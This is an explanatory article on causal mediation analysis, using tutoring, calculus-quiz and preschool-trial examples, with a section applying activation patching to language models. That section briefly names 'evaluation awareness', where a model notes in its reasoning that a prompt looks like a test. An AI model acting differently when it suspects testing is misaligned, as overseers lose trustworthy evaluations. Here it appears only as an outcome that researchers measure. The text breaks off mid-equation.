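# Mediation analysis and its errors: from education trials to explanations of AI behaviour

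## What a mediation analysis claims and what it assumes

Mediation analysis is a family of statistical methods for estimating how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Researchers in education, psychology and epidemiology use it when they know an intervention works and want to know how. The methods go back to Sewall Wright's path analysis of the 1920s. AI researchers now make claims of the same form, such as that a language model refuses a request because of one component inside it.

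Suppose a school offers tutoring to some of its pupils, chosen by lottery. At the end of the year, the tutored pupils average 60 on the exam and the others average 50. The tutored pupils also studied on their own for three hours a week, while the others studied for one. Tutoring is the treatment (the cause the school varies), private study time is the mediator (a variable through which tutoring may affect the outcome), and the exam score is the outcome. The total effect is the average change in the outcome that the treatment causes, in this case 10 points. The indirect effect is the part that comes from the change in study time. The direct effect is the part that comes through every other route, such as clearer explanations or better exam technique.

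Because tutors were assigned at random, comparing the two groups gives both the total effect of tutoring and its effect on study time, which is two hours. The comparison does not show how many of the 10 points came through those two hours. *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, a 2014 review article by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, uses nearly the same example, in which an educational programme may raise exam results by increasing homework. If most of the gain comes through homework, the school could encourage homework more cheaply and drop the programme.

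### Scores that no pupil can show

Let T = 1 stand for a pupil with a tutor and T = 0 for a pupil without one. Each pupil has two potential study times, M(1) with a tutor and M(0) without, and a potential score Y(t, m) for every combination of treatment t and study time m. Her score with a tutor is Y(1, M(1)), and her score without one is Y(0, M(0)). A nested counterfactual combines the treatment from one condition with the study time from the other. Y(1, M(0)) is the score she would get with a tutor if she studied only as much as she would have without one. Y(0, M(1)) is the score she would get without a tutor if she studied as much as she would have with one.

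Suppose Ana wins a place. Her exam score is Y(1, M(1)). To observe Y(1, M(0)), a researcher would have to hold her study time at the hours she would have studied without a tutor, and nobody knows that number, because she has a tutor. If she had lost the lottery, the researcher would have observed M(0) but not her score with tutoring. Swapping conditions the following year does not solve this, because Ana is then a year older and has already been tutored. A pupil whose study time does not change under tutoring does produce Y(1, M(0)), since her M(0) and M(1) are equal, but a researcher cannot identify such pupils from the data. The epidemiologists Robins and Greenland (1992) began the formal study of this problem in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*.

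The notation Y(t, m) makes sense only if the outcome depends on the mediator's value and not on how that value came about, as Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010) point out in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*. Three hours that a pupil chooses must have the same effect on her score as three hours that a parent enforces.

### The effects, with one worked example

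Suppose that someone did know all four mean scores.

| | Study time as without a tutor, M(0) | Study time as with a tutor, M(1) |
|---|---|---|
| No tutor | 50 | 52 |
| Tutor | 53 | 60 |

Extra study alone adds 2 points, a tutor alone adds 3, and the two together add 10. This could happen if the tutor teaches pupils how to practise, so that an hour of study is worth 1 point to an untutored pupil and 3.5 points to a tutored one. The standard effects are differences between cells, averaged over pupils.

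| Effect | Formula | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 10 |
| Pure indirect effect | Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 2 |
| Total indirect effect | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) | 7 |
| Mediated interaction | total indirect effect − pure indirect effect | 5 |
| Pure direct effect | Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 3 |
| Controlled direct effect at m hours | Y(1, m) − Y(0, m) | 3 at one hour, 8 at three |

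The share of the gain that came through study time is 20% by one definition and 70% by another, and both figures are correct. The pure indirect effect is the change in the outcome when only the mediator moves to its treated value and everything else stays untreated. A head teacher who replaces the tutors with a homework room that produces the same extra hours should therefore expect a gain of 2 points over having neither. The total indirect effect is the drop in the outcome when the treatment stays on and only the mediator returns to its untreated value. If the school keeps the tutors but pupils return to their old study habits, it stands to lose 7 points.

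The 5 points between them are the mediated interaction, the part of the effect that appears only when mediator and treatment change together. In the tutoring example, it is half of the total effect. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives it as Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) + Y(0, M(0)). Statisticians often treat this term as a nuisance, but Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that it can be useful to clinicians.

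The controlled direct effect is the effect of the treatment when the mediator is held at the same value for everyone. It is the easiest of these quantities to picture as a policy (every pupil studies exactly two hours), and it requires no knowledge of what any individual would have done. But it changes with the value chosen, and at two hours it would be 5.5 points. It also has no indirect counterpart, because holding study time fixed shuts off the route through study time, but there is no variable a researcher could hold fixed to shut off the direct route.

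The names are confusing because papers use "natural indirect effect" for two different quantities. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a 2001 conference paper that went online in 2013, uses it for the pure version, with the treatment held at its reference value. *Methods of analysis for survival outcomes with time-updated mediators* uses it for the total version. Imai and colleagues use it for both and tell them apart by a subscript-like index, crediting the words "pure" and "total" to a 2003 paper by Robins. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* avoids the problem by writing "pure natural" and "total natural". Pearl objects to the total version because it describes a change in the opposite direction, from treated to untreated, and so does not compare cleanly with the direct effect. Its defenders like it because it and the pure direct effect add up to the total effect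 (7 + 3 = 10). Readers therefore need the formula to interpret a claim that a variable "mediates 70% of the effect".

### The product of coefficients

For decades most researchers did not face this choice, because the standard method allowed for only one indirect effect. Baron and Kenny (1986), in *The Moderator-Mediator Variable Distinction in Social Psychological Research*, told researchers to fit three regressions, that is, three straight-line formulas that predict one variable from others. One predicts the mediator from the treatment, another predicts the outcome from the treatment alone, and the last predicts the outcome from treatment and mediator together. The two that matter for the estimate are:

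M = constant + a·T + error

Y = constant + c·T + b·M + error

Baron and Kenny required that the treatment affect the mediator, that the treatment affect the outcome, and that the mediator still affect the outcome with the treatment in the same equation. If adding the mediator shrinks the coefficient on the treatment, the researcher may call this mediation, and if the coefficient shrinks to zero, perfect mediation. The indirect effect is the product a × b, where a is the hours that tutoring adds and b is the points that each hour adds. Sobel's formula gives an approximate test of its significance. Imai and colleagues reported in 2010 that Baron and Kenny's paper had more than 17,000 citations. They also noted that the second requirement is unnecessary, because a direct effect of opposite sign can cancel the indirect effect and leave a total effect of zero.

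The method has trouble when treatment and mediator interact. In the tutoring example, a is 2 hours, but b is 1 point per hour for untutored pupils and 3.5 for tutored ones. If the two groups are the same size and their study times are equally spread, the regression gives a b of 2.25, halfway between the two, and the product is 4.5 points. That is 45% of the gain, and it answers neither head teacher's question. Imai and colleagues fix this by adding a term for treatment times mediator to the outcome equation. The product is then 2 × 1 = 2 points for the pure indirect effect and 2 × 3.5 = 7 points for the total indirect effect.

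It is harder to correct for a common cause that the analysis leaves out. Baron and Kenny stated two assumptions: that the researcher measures the mediator without error, and that the outcome does not cause the mediator. They did not mention mediator-outcome confounders, which are variables that affect both the mediator and the outcome. Motivation is a likely example. Motivated pupils study longer and also do better on exams for other reasons, such as paying attention in class, so b includes some of the effect of motivation as well as the effect of study. The lottery does not prevent this, because it balances motivation between pupils with and without tutors, but not between pupils who study a lot and pupils who study little.

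Adding the mediator to the regression can bias the estimate of the direct effect, even though the lottery seemed to rule out bias. Among pupils who study three hours, those without a tutor do so on their own, while some of those with a tutor would have studied less without one. The untutored pupils in this group are therefore more motivated on average, which makes tutoring look worse than it is. Judd and Kenny had warned about this kind of confounder in 1981. According to Pearl, the 1986 article omitted the warning and most researchers in psychology and the social sciences then ignored it.

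### What randomisation secures

Robins and Greenland showed that adjusting for the intermediate variable, the most common way of estimating a direct effect, can give a biased answer. They also showed that randomising only the exposure cannot separate direct from indirect effects, even in a crossover trial, where each person spends time in both conditions. If an intervention can block the intermediate variable, a trial that randomises both the exposure and that intervention can separate the two effects, but only if the exposure and the intermediate variable never interact.

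Randomising both tutoring and study time is not enough to estimate the natural effects when the two interact. Such a trial shows how tutored pupils score on average at one hour of study, at two hours and so on. But Y(1, M(0)) requires the tutored score at one hour for only the pupils who would have studied one hour without a tutor, and nobody can pick those pupils out in the tutored group. Pearl's review says that researchers then abandoned the natural effects for nine years because they regarded them as having no empirical content.

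Pearl's 2001 paper revived natural effects, in part by showing a use for them. Suppose a drug causes headaches and the company that makes it plans to remove this side effect. The company wants to know whether the drug will still work once patients stop taking aspirin for the headaches. It will cut one causal path and leave each patient's habits otherwise unchanged, so a controlled effect, which assumes that aspirin intake is fixed, doesn't apply. The paper also stated conditions under which ordinary data identify natural effects, meaning that the available data and the stated assumptions fix a single value for each effect. Without identification, a larger sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't make it an estimate of the right quantity.

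Imai and colleagues reformulated those conditions as a two-part assumption called sequential ignorability, the version most applied researchers now cite. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and X stands for characteristics the researcher measured before the treatment, such as last year's grades.

Treatment ignorability: {Y(t′, m), M(t)} ⊥ T, given X

Mediator ignorability: Y(t′, m) ⊥ M(t), given T = t and X

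Treatment ignorability states that, among pupils with the same X, who gets a tutor is as good as random. A lottery secures this. Mediator ignorability states that, among pupils with the same X and the same treatment, who studies how long is also as good as random. A lottery for tutoring places does nothing to secure that, and no test on the data can confirm it. (A further, more technical condition is that every treatment and every study time has some chance of occurring in each kind of pupil.)

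If both parts hold, the calculation is short. Pearl's review illustrates it with made-up data. Among students in the programme, 80% of those who did more than three hours of homework a week passed the exam, and 40% of the rest did. Outside the programme, the rates were 30% and 20%. The programme raised the share of students who did that much homework from 40% to 75%. We estimate the mean of Y(1, M(0)) by weighting the pass rates inside the programme by the homework habits outside it: 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.56. The actual pass rates are 0.70 inside and 0.24 outside, so the total effect is 0.46 and the total indirect effect is 0.70 − 0.56 = 0.14, about 30% of the total effect. Weighting the pass rates outside the programme by the homework habits inside it gives 0.275 for the mean of Y(0, M(1)), so the pure indirect effect is 0.275 − 0.24 = 0.035, less than 8% of the total effect. Pearl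 describes the larger share of the gain as "owed to" homework and the smaller share as "explained by" it.

Mediator ignorability can easily fail, even when the treatment is randomised. Imai and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 136 students watched one of two newscasts about a Ku Klux Klan rally, which presented it either as a matter of free speech or as a threat to public order. The original researchers believed that the public order newscast lowered tolerance for the Klan by making viewers care more about public order. They randomised the newscast but could not randomise how much each student cared about public order. Conservative viewers tend to care more about it and may sometimes also have more sympathy for the Klan, whichever newscast they see. For such cases, Imai and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong an unmeasured confounder would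 have to be to change the conclusion.

Mediator ignorability can also fail when no single trait, such as ideology, is an obvious cause. *Uncovering Causal Mechanisms* (Chetty and Imai, 2025), a lecture for economists, shows that the average of a product need not equal the product of the averages. Suppose tutoring leads half the pupils to study for four extra hours, which do nothing for their scores. The other half do not change their study time, though each extra hour would have raised their scores by 2 points. On average, tutoring adds two hours of study, and an extra hour of study adds 1 point. A pair of randomised experiments could correctly establish both averages. Their product is 2 points, yet tutoring has not raised any pupil's score through study time. In other cases, the true indirect effect can even have the opposite sign to the product.

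Researchers disagree about whether to estimate quantities of this kind, and Naimi et al. (2014) review the dispute. It is largely about the assumption that Y(1, m) and M(0) are independent, which is called "cross-world" because the two belong to conditions that never occur together for the same person. No experiment on people could check this assumption, so the objection seems fair for studies of pupils and patients.

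### Interventional effects

The covariates X in sequential ignorability come before the treatment, though Pearl's later review requires only that the treatment does not affect them. Suppose that tutoring raises confidence, and that confidence makes pupils both study longer and perform better in the exam hall. Confidence is then a post-treatment confounder, a mediator-outcome confounder that the treatment changes. With such a confounder, the data do not in general identify the natural effects, even if the researcher has measured confidence perfectly.

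Statisticians introduced interventional effects for this situation. The interventional indirect effect is the effect of shifting the mediator's distribution, with each pupil given a random draw instead of her own counterfactual value. Let G(1) be a study time drawn at random from those of similar pupils with a tutor, and G(0) one drawn from those of similar pupils without. The effect, in the form that *Inverse probability weighting-based mediation analysis for microbiome data* uses, is the average of

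Y(1, G(1)) − Y(1, G(0)).

The definition no longer refers to what Ana herself would have done in the other condition, so the cross-world assumption is no longer needed. A measured post-treatment confounder no longer prevents identification, and a school could in principle run the experiment by assigning study times at random in the right proportions.

However, this changes the quantity being estimated. The interventional direct and indirect effects add up to an interventional total, which, as Chetty and Imai stress, need not equal the total effect that the lottery measured. For example, with the two kinds of pupil described above, random draws would give some of the extra hours to the pupils who benefit from study. The interventional indirect effect would then be 2 points, although no pupil gains anything through her own response to tutoring. The new definition also does not remove unmeasured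 confounding. *How Much Chronic Disease Out-of-Pocket Expenditure Runs Through Pain?* analyses Korean survey data that did not record how severe each patient's disease was, and acknowledges that the advantage of interventional effects in that setting is "one of definition rather than of identification".

### Rerunning a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A lookup table first turns each token of the input into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, units called attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and a second block transforms the list at each position separately. Both add their results to the list, which goes on to the next layer. After the last layer, the model converts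 the final list into probabilities. A program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. A component's activations are the numbers it outputs while processing an input.

Because the program draws tokens at random, the same prompt can lead to different texts. A rollout is one sampled run, including any written reasoning and the answer. Researchers usually measure an outcome such as refusal as a rate over many rollouts. The reasoning sometimes contains a remark that the prompt looks like a test. Researchers use the term evaluation awareness for a model's recognition that someone is testing it, and call it "verbalized" when it appears in the written reasoning.

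The layers transform their input according to the model's weights, which are numbers set during training and fixed while the model is in use. After a long first phase of training on general text, developers often continue with three stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a sum. In an AI study, a treatment may be a change to the prompt, a change to an activation or one of these training stages.

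Chetty and Imai describe the design that comes closest to solving this problem for human subjects. The experimenter randomises the treatment and records each person's mediator and outcome, then puts the same people in the opposite condition, holds each person's mediator at the value recorded in the first round, and measures the outcome again. This design identifies the natural effects, provided that nothing carries over from the first round to the second. With pupils, something nearly always would, but a language model with fixed weights keeps nothing from one run to the next unless someone puts it in the input.

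An experimenter can therefore run a model on an untreated prompt and record one component's activation, M(0). She can then run the same model on the treated prompt, replace that component's activation with M(0), and see how the output changes. The patched output is Y(1, M(0)) for that single case. Replacing an activation with its value from another input is called activation patching, and whether it yields the pure or the total indirect effect depends on which run receives the patch. Steering, a related technique, also changes internal values directly. The experimenter adds or subtracts a direction in the model's activations (a fixed list of numbers that corresponds to some property) to strengthen or weaken that property.

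## Study time and early mathematics skills: mediators confounded with the outcome

Education researchers cannot return a pupil to the same starting point and change the conditions, so they usually assign a programme at random, measure a proposed mediator and add it to a regression. If the mediator and the outcome share a cause, the mediator can appear to explain the programme's whole effect even when it explains none of it.

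### Weekly quizzes and hours of study

*Mediation Analysis is Counterintuitively Invalid* (Simonsohn, 2022), a post on the methods blog Data Colada, describes an experiment in a calculus course. Randomly chosen students take a weekly quiz and get better grades in the final exam. The researcher uses Baron and Kenny's regressions to test whether the quizzes worked by making students study more.

Love of mathematics is a confounder, as motivation was in the tutoring example, so the coefficient on hours of study is too high. The confounding also biases the coefficient on quizzes, even though the researcher assigned those by lottery.

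Simonsohn explains it with a bet. Suppose you have to bet on which of two students, Alexa or Siri, did better in the exam. Alexa's class had quizzes and Siri's did not, so Alexa is the better bet. Then you learn that both studied for 28 hours. Siri studied that much without quizzes, so she probably likes mathematics more and is now the better bet. Among students with equal study time, having had quizzes predicts a lower exam score, even though quizzes help.

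A regression makes the same adjustment. Suppose an hour of study causes a gain of 1 percentage point, the confounded association is 3 points an hour, and the regression estimates about 2. For a student who studied five extra hours because of the quizzes, it predicts a gain of 10 points when the real gain is 5. Least squares can reduce that error only by lowering the coefficient on quizzes. Simonsohn also simulated data in which none of the effect went through the mediator, and the standard analysis estimated that 100% of it did.

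### The bias in a linear model

A model with two equations can produce the same result. Let X be 1 for students with quizzes and 0 for the rest, M the hours studied, and Y the exam score. The equations leave out constants.

M = 4X + U + e

Y = 2X + U + noise

U is diligence, measured so that one unit adds an hour of study and a point to the exam score. The term e covers everything else that affects study time, such as a part-time job. U, e and the noise are independent of one another and of X, and U and e have the same variance. M does not appear in the equation for Y, so the true indirect effect is zero, and studying ten more hours would not change a student's score. The quizzes add 2 points through something other than study time, perhaps by giving students practice at working under time pressure.

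Now regress Y on X and M. Because X is in the equation, the coefficient on M depends only on how hours and scores vary within each group, where hours vary by U + e and scores by U + noise:

b = Cov(U + e, U + noise) / Var(U + e) = Var(U) / [Var(U) + Var(e)] = 0.5

The quizzes add 4 hours, so the estimated indirect effect is 4 × 0.5 = 2 points. The estimated direct effect is the rest of the total effect, 2 − 2 = 0. The estimated share mediated is therefore 100%, although the true share is 0%.

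Suppose two students study for the same number of hours, but only one has quizzes. U + e is 4 higher for the student without quizzes. On average, half of that difference is diligence, which adds 2 points to that student's score, the same amount that quizzes add to the other's. Their expected scores are therefore equal, so quizzes seem to have no effect once hours are held fixed. A college that believed this might replace the quizzes with four hours of compulsory study, and its students would lose the full 2 points.

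More generally, suppose that a unit of U adds d hours and g points, and that the treatment adds a hours. The error in b is then

B = d·g·Var(U) / [d²·Var(U) + Var(e)]

and the error in the indirect effect is a × B. The direct effect is wrong by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the two still add up to the correct total and nothing looks amiss. The factor a has an awkward consequence. Researchers are pleased when a programme moves the mediator a long way, but that multiplies the error. If the quizzes added 8 hours and everything else stayed the same, the analysis would report 200% mediation and a direct effect of −2.

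The regression can also understate mediation. This happens if students who find calculus hard study longer and still get lower scores, because d and g then have opposite signs. Simonsohn treats this case as odd, but it seems common enough in a calculus class.

Suppose that the noise, U and e are normally distributed with equal variance. Imagine a second course with no confounder, in which each hour of study really does add half a point and quizzes affect scores only through study time. With a suitable amount of noise, this course would produce exactly the same joint distribution of quizzes, hours and scores as the first. Mediation is 0% in the first course and 100% in the second, but no statistical test on these three variables could distinguish the two courses, however large the class.

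Simonsohn concludes that the problem probably affects the vast majority of published mediation analyses. He reasons that anyone who runs one expects the treatment to make the mediator and outcome move together, and should expect other causes to do so too. This is a good reason to expect some bias, but the bias may not be large, because B is small when U explains little of the variation in the mediator or has little effect on the outcome. To learn how large the bias is in practice, researchers need to compare a regression's prediction with the result of a trial.

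### A preschool mathematics trial

Children who know more mathematics when they start school tend to know more years later. In 2007, Duncan and colleagues analysed six longitudinal data sets and found that children who scored one standard deviation (SD, the usual unit for the spread of scores) higher in early mathematics scored 0.42 SD higher later, on average, after adjustment for many background characteristics. According to skill-building theories, early skill causes later skill because children use counting to learn addition, and addition to learn multiplication. If so, a programme that raises early mathematics by some amount should raise later mathematics by that amount times the regression coefficient. This product is the a × b of a mediation analysis, with early skill as the mediator.

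In *Risky Business*, Bailey, Duncan and colleagues (2018) tested the prediction against a randomised trial, knowing that their own earlier papers were among those at risk. The trial, TRIAD, took place in 42 schools serving low-income neighbourhoods in Buffalo and Boston. The trial's researchers sorted the schools into eight blocks by state test scores and randomised within blocks. Some schools taught a preschool mathematics curriculum called Building Blocks for 15 to 30 minutes a day, some taught it and also trained the kindergarten and first-grade teachers to build on it, and the rest carried on as usual. Bailey and colleagues excluded the schools with the extra training, leaving 30 schools. Their table of sample characteristics lists 456 children with the curriculum and 378 without. About 85% of the children qualified for free or reduced-price school lunches.

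At the end of preschool, the programme children were 0.63 SD ahead of the control group, enough to move a child from the middle of that group to about its 74th percentile. The gains covered counting, patterns, geometry and measurement.

For the correlational prediction, Bailey and colleagues used only the control children. They regressed each later mathematics score on the score at the end of preschool, controlling for the score at preschool entry, sex, ethnicity, age, mother's education, school lunch status, English proficiency, special education and the block of schools. The table multiplies their coefficients by 0.63 and sets the result beside the difference between programme and control children. (Bailey and colleagues make the same comparison the other way round, by dividing the measured differences by 0.63.)

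| Mathematics test | Coefficient on end-of-preschool score | Predicted gain (SD) | Measured gain (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten, spring | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| First grade, spring | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Fourth grade, autumn | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Fourth grade, spring | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Fifth grade, spring | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The prediction is close after one year and much too high after that. The measured gains in fourth and fifth grade are not statistically distinguishable from zero. They are imprecise, partly because about 40% of the children missed those tests, in almost equal proportions in the two groups. Even so, the correlational estimate fell inside the trial's confidence interval on only one of the five occasions.

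In the spring of fourth grade, the regression implies an indirect effect of 0.31 SD, but the total effect is about zero. Either the coefficient is too large, or the programme also lowered later mathematics achievement by about 0.31 SD through some other route. The second explanation is hard to believe, because the programme was half an hour a day of preschool mathematics.

### Why the regression predicted too much

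Bailey and colleagues attribute the result to stable causes that the controls did not capture. They suggest general cognitive ability, personality, family and neighbourhood, all of which affect a child's mathematics at both four and ten. A preschool curriculum can raise the score at four without changing these causes much, and the child's later scores then drift back to what they would have been without the curriculum.

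They have some evidence for this besides the gap itself. If early skill affected achievement through a chain of later skills, its correlation with achievement should shrink by some fraction at every link, as the trial's gains roughly did. Instead, the correlations shrink a little and then level off. Early mathematics also predicts later reading almost as well as it predicts later mathematics. In a national survey of American children who started kindergarten in 1998, mathematics at entry correlated at 0.66 with fifth-grade mathematics and 0.63 with fifth-grade reading. Reading at entry correlated at only 0.51 with fifth-grade reading. A shared background cause would produce this pattern, whereas learning to count is unlikely to improve a child's reading as much as her arithmetic.

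Bailey and colleagues then fitted a model in which each score depends on the previous score and on one unmeasured factor that persists throughout childhood. Across three correlational data sets, the weighted average effect of one year's mathematics on the next was 0.35, so about a third of any gain should carry over from each year to the next. The corresponding figure from three randomised interventions, including TRIAD, was 0.44. The model's average fell inside the confidence interval of every later impact in TRIAD. However, the underlying estimates range from 0.04 to 0.58, and the model gives a large role to a persistent factor that it does not specify. It also assumes that the programme did not change that factor.

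An earlier paper from the same trial, *Fadeout in an Early Mathematics Intervention* (Bailey and colleagues, 2016), comes closest to a real Alexa and Siri. It compared programme and control children who had the same score after the programme. The control children, who had reached that score without the programme, went on to do better. The paper attributed about 72% of the fadeout to differences that existed before the programme began.

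There are two possible explanations besides confounding. The first is that a test score may not be the same mediator when a curriculum produces it as when years of experience do. Bailey and colleagues suggest that a control child probably has a longer and richer history with numbers than a programme child with the same score. If so, the notation Y(t, m) is inadequate, because it is valid only if it doesn't matter how the mediator got its value. The second is the scale of the test. Wan, Bond and colleagues (2021), in *Is intervention fadeout a scaling artifact?*, rescaled the scores from a well-known early mathematics trial without changing the children's order. The fadeout remained under most of these rescalings, but they could remove or even reverse it by giving most weight to differences near the typical first-grade score. Of the three explanations, only stable confounding explains why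 early mathematics predicts reading so well, and it probably accounts for most of the gap.

### Using the lottery to estimate the second step

A regression among control children gives a poor estimate of the effect of early skill, so researchers have tried to estimate it from the randomisation instead. Watts, Duncan and colleagues (2018), in *What Is the Long-Run Impact of Learning Mathematics During Preschool?*, used assignment to the TRIAD programme as an instrument, meaning a variable that changes the mediator and affects the outcome only through it. In its simplest form, the method divides the effect of assignment on later mathematics by its effect on early mathematics. Among 410 children, each SD of gain that the programme produced at age four led to a gain of 0.24 SD in late elementary school. That was about half the estimate from correlational models, and about 35% less than the estimate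 from the best-controlled regressions on national data.

Diligence and family background do not bias this estimate, because the lottery balanced them. But the method assumes complete mediation, meaning that the programme affects later mathematics only through early mathematics, so it cannot show how much mediation there was. In the calculus model, the instrument would give 2 points divided by 4 hours, or half a point per hour. The regression gave the same answer, but the true value is zero.

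A trial with many sites can relax the requirement that the programme's whole effect pass through the measured skill. If sites differ in how far they moved that skill, researchers can check whether those with larger early gains also had larger later gains, while allowing for an effect through other routes that is the same at every site. Hart, Botvin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Using experimental variation to examine the (co-)development of cognitive and social-emotional skills*, using a trial of Head Start, the US federal preschool programme for low-income families. The trial randomised 4,667 children across 84 local agencies, and they treated each agency as a small experiment. About 38% of an agency's effect on cognitive skills remained after one year and 27% after two. A conventional regression on the control children gave estimates of how strongly a skill affects the same skill later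 that were on average 67% larger than those from the experimental analysis.

The regressions did not consistently overstate the effect of one kind of skill on another, and they gave smaller estimates than the trial for the effect of cognitive on social-emotional skills. This suggests that confounding does not always inflate estimates, but the evidence is weak because only one of the estimated effects of one skill on another was statistically significant. The agencies were also small, with about 30 programme children and 18 control children each. If the programme group at one agency happened to be more able, that agency would look successful on every test. The method also leaves some room for confounding, because an agency that teaches mathematics well may do other things well.

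In *Predicting Persistence and Fadeout Across Multi-Site RCTs* (Watts, Botvin and colleagues, 2026), the size of a mathematics curriculum's effect at the end of the programme strongly predicted the size of its effect a year later. Researchers disagree about how much of an early gain persists, and ordinary regressions have overestimated it.

### Covariates and baseline measures

Defenders of mediation analysis can reply that the calculus researcher left out a variable. Sequential ignorability allows for measured covariates, and these solve the problem when they capture the confounder. If she had measured diligence perfectly and included it in the regression, the coefficient on hours would have fallen to 0 and the direct effect would have risen to 2.

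It is hard to know which covariates to collect. The most practical advice is to measure the mediator and the outcome before treatment and include both as covariates, which *Adjusting for Baseline Measurements of the Mediators and Outcome* calls a necessary first step. In the calculus course, these covariates would be each student's study hours and test score from the previous term. A stable trait such as diligence would have affected both.

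How much this helps depends on how well the earlier measures reflect the trait. Suppose last term's hours equal U plus an independent disturbance with the same variance as e. Adding them to the regression lowers the coefficient on this term's hours from 1/2 to 1/3, and the estimated share of mediation from 100% to 67%. Also adding an equally noisy score from last term lowers the estimated share to 50%. Both corrections are worthwhile, but the estimate remains well above the true share, which is 0%.

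The preschool trial also gave mixed results. In the 2016 analysis, prior achievement statistically accounted for the differences between programme and control children with equal scores, which supports the use of baseline measures. In *Risky Business*, adjusting for the score at preschool entry and the other characteristics reduced the coefficients by about 0.2, but they still predicted a fourth-grade gain of 0.3 SD that did not appear. A researcher with only the control group's data could not have known that the adjustment was insufficient.

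### Sensitivity analysis

When a confounder may still be missing, researchers can ask how strong it would have to be to overturn the result. *Three Sensitivity-Analysis Methods to Assess Unmeasured Pretreatment Confounding Bias*, a simulation study from 2025, compares three ways to do this for experiments that randomise only the treatment. Alvarez Bartolo's master's thesis, *A Simulation Study Assessing Mediator to Outcome Confounding Bias in Mediation Analysis* (2022), describes the same methods. They are easiest to follow in the calculus model when U, e and the noise have the same variance.

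- The correlated-residuals method, which Imai and colleagues developed, uses the correlation between the error in the mediator equation and the error in the outcome equation. Sequential ignorability sets it to zero. The researcher tries other values and finds the one at which the indirect effect disappears, which in the calculus model is 0.5.
- The left-out-variables-error method uses two correlations, one between the missing confounder and the mediator and one between the confounder and the outcome. The researcher plots the pairs that would reduce the indirect effect to zero. In the calculus model, these are the pairs whose product is 0.5 within each treatment group, such as 0.71 and 0.71.
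- The phantom-variable method adds the confounder to the model as a variable with no data. The researcher fixes its effects on mediator and outcome at chosen values and re-estimates everything else. If she happened to choose the true values, the estimated effect of study time would be zero.

All of them yield a threshold, and the researcher must judge from outside knowledge whether a real confounder could reach it. In the calculus course she would probably judge wrongly, because a correlation of 0.71 with both study time and exam scores seems implausibly high for a trait, and she might well call the false result robust. Yet Bailey and colleagues cite a study in which a general factor from cognitive tests correlated at 0.83 with a general factor from school achievement tests. Confounders in education can be that strong, particularly when U stands for several traits at once.

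The 2025 study found that, under all three methods, results are less susceptible to confounding when the true effect of the mediator on the outcome is large. It therefore suggests looking at the size of that effect first and applying one of the methods for more detail. This seems reasonable when confounding is modest, but the researcher sees only the estimated effect, which already includes the bias. In the calculus model, she would estimate an effect of half a point per hour when the true effect is zero. Sensitivity analysis is most useful for exposing weak claims, because there is little reason to trust an indirect effect that vanishes with a confounder of 0.1.

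### Randomising the mediator

The surest way to deal with confounding is to randomise the mediator as well as the treatment. Alvarez Bartolo lists three designs. In sequential double randomisation, one experiment randomises the treatment and measures the mediator, and another randomises the mediator and measures the outcome. A concurrent design randomises the treatment and the mediator in the same experiment. A parallel design splits the participants into two experiments, one that randomises only the treatment and one that randomises both.

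Any of these would expose the error in the calculus example. For example, the college could assign four hours a week of supervised study by lottery. The winners would be no more diligent than the other students and their scores would not rise, so the researcher would learn that b is 0, not 0.5.

These designs still do not identify the natural effects when treatment and mediator interact, and the product of two average effects can be wrong. Supervised hours may differ from hours that a student chooses. A college can usually only offer or require the hours, and some students will ignore the offer or requirement.

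In the preschool case, it is not clear what it would mean to assign the mediator, early mathematics skill. Raudenbush and Hong (2017), in *Three Mediation Stories, Three Analytic Strategies*, discuss whether cognitive skill explains why college graduates earn more. They argue that skill is not a causal variable, because nobody can choose or be assigned high skill. The same difficulty applies to early mathematics skill. A school can assign lessons, but these may also change a child's vocabulary or interest in school.

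Raudenbush and Hong suggest testing a narrower claim, that college raises earnings only by raising skill. The researcher would look for people whose skill would be about the same whether or not they went to college. If college still raises their earnings a great deal, the claim is false. In the preschool case, she would look for children whose mathematics the programme would not have changed and see whether they still did better later. No one can observe who these children are, so she has to predict it from information about them from before the programme started.

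## Perry Preschool: several skills changed by one programme

A preschool programme can improve a child's test scores, behaviour and interest in school at the same time, and each of these may affect the others as well as the child's adult life. A study that attributes an adult effect to one of them has to separate its influence from that of the rest.

### The experiment

In the 1960s, researchers in Ypsilanti, Michigan, randomly assigned 58 African American children from poor families to the Perry Preschool Program and 65 to a control group. All the children had low IQ scores. Those in the programme attended preschool for two and a half hours every weekday during the school year, most of them for two years. They practised planning tasks, cooperating and settling disputes. A teacher also visited each mother at home for an hour and a half every week. Both groups then entered the same public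 school, and researchers followed them to age 40.

The gain in IQ soon faded. At age four, the programme boys averaged 94.9 and the control boys 83.1, but by age eight the averages were 88.3 and 89.1. The programme still had large effects in adulthood. By age 40, the programme men had been arrested 8.2 times on average and the control men 12.4 times. At that age, 70% of the programme men had jobs, compared with 50% of the control men.

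In *Understanding the Mechanisms Through Which an Influential Early Childhood Program Boosted Adult Outcomes*, Heckman, Pinto and Savelyev (2013) divided Perry Preschool's effects on adult outcomes among cognition, externalizing behaviour (such as aggression and rule-breaking), academic motivation and unmeasured skills.

### How the decomposition works

The method extends the product of coefficients to three mediators. For each adult outcome Y, the model is

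Y = constant + τ·T + α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + α₃θ₃ + β·X + error

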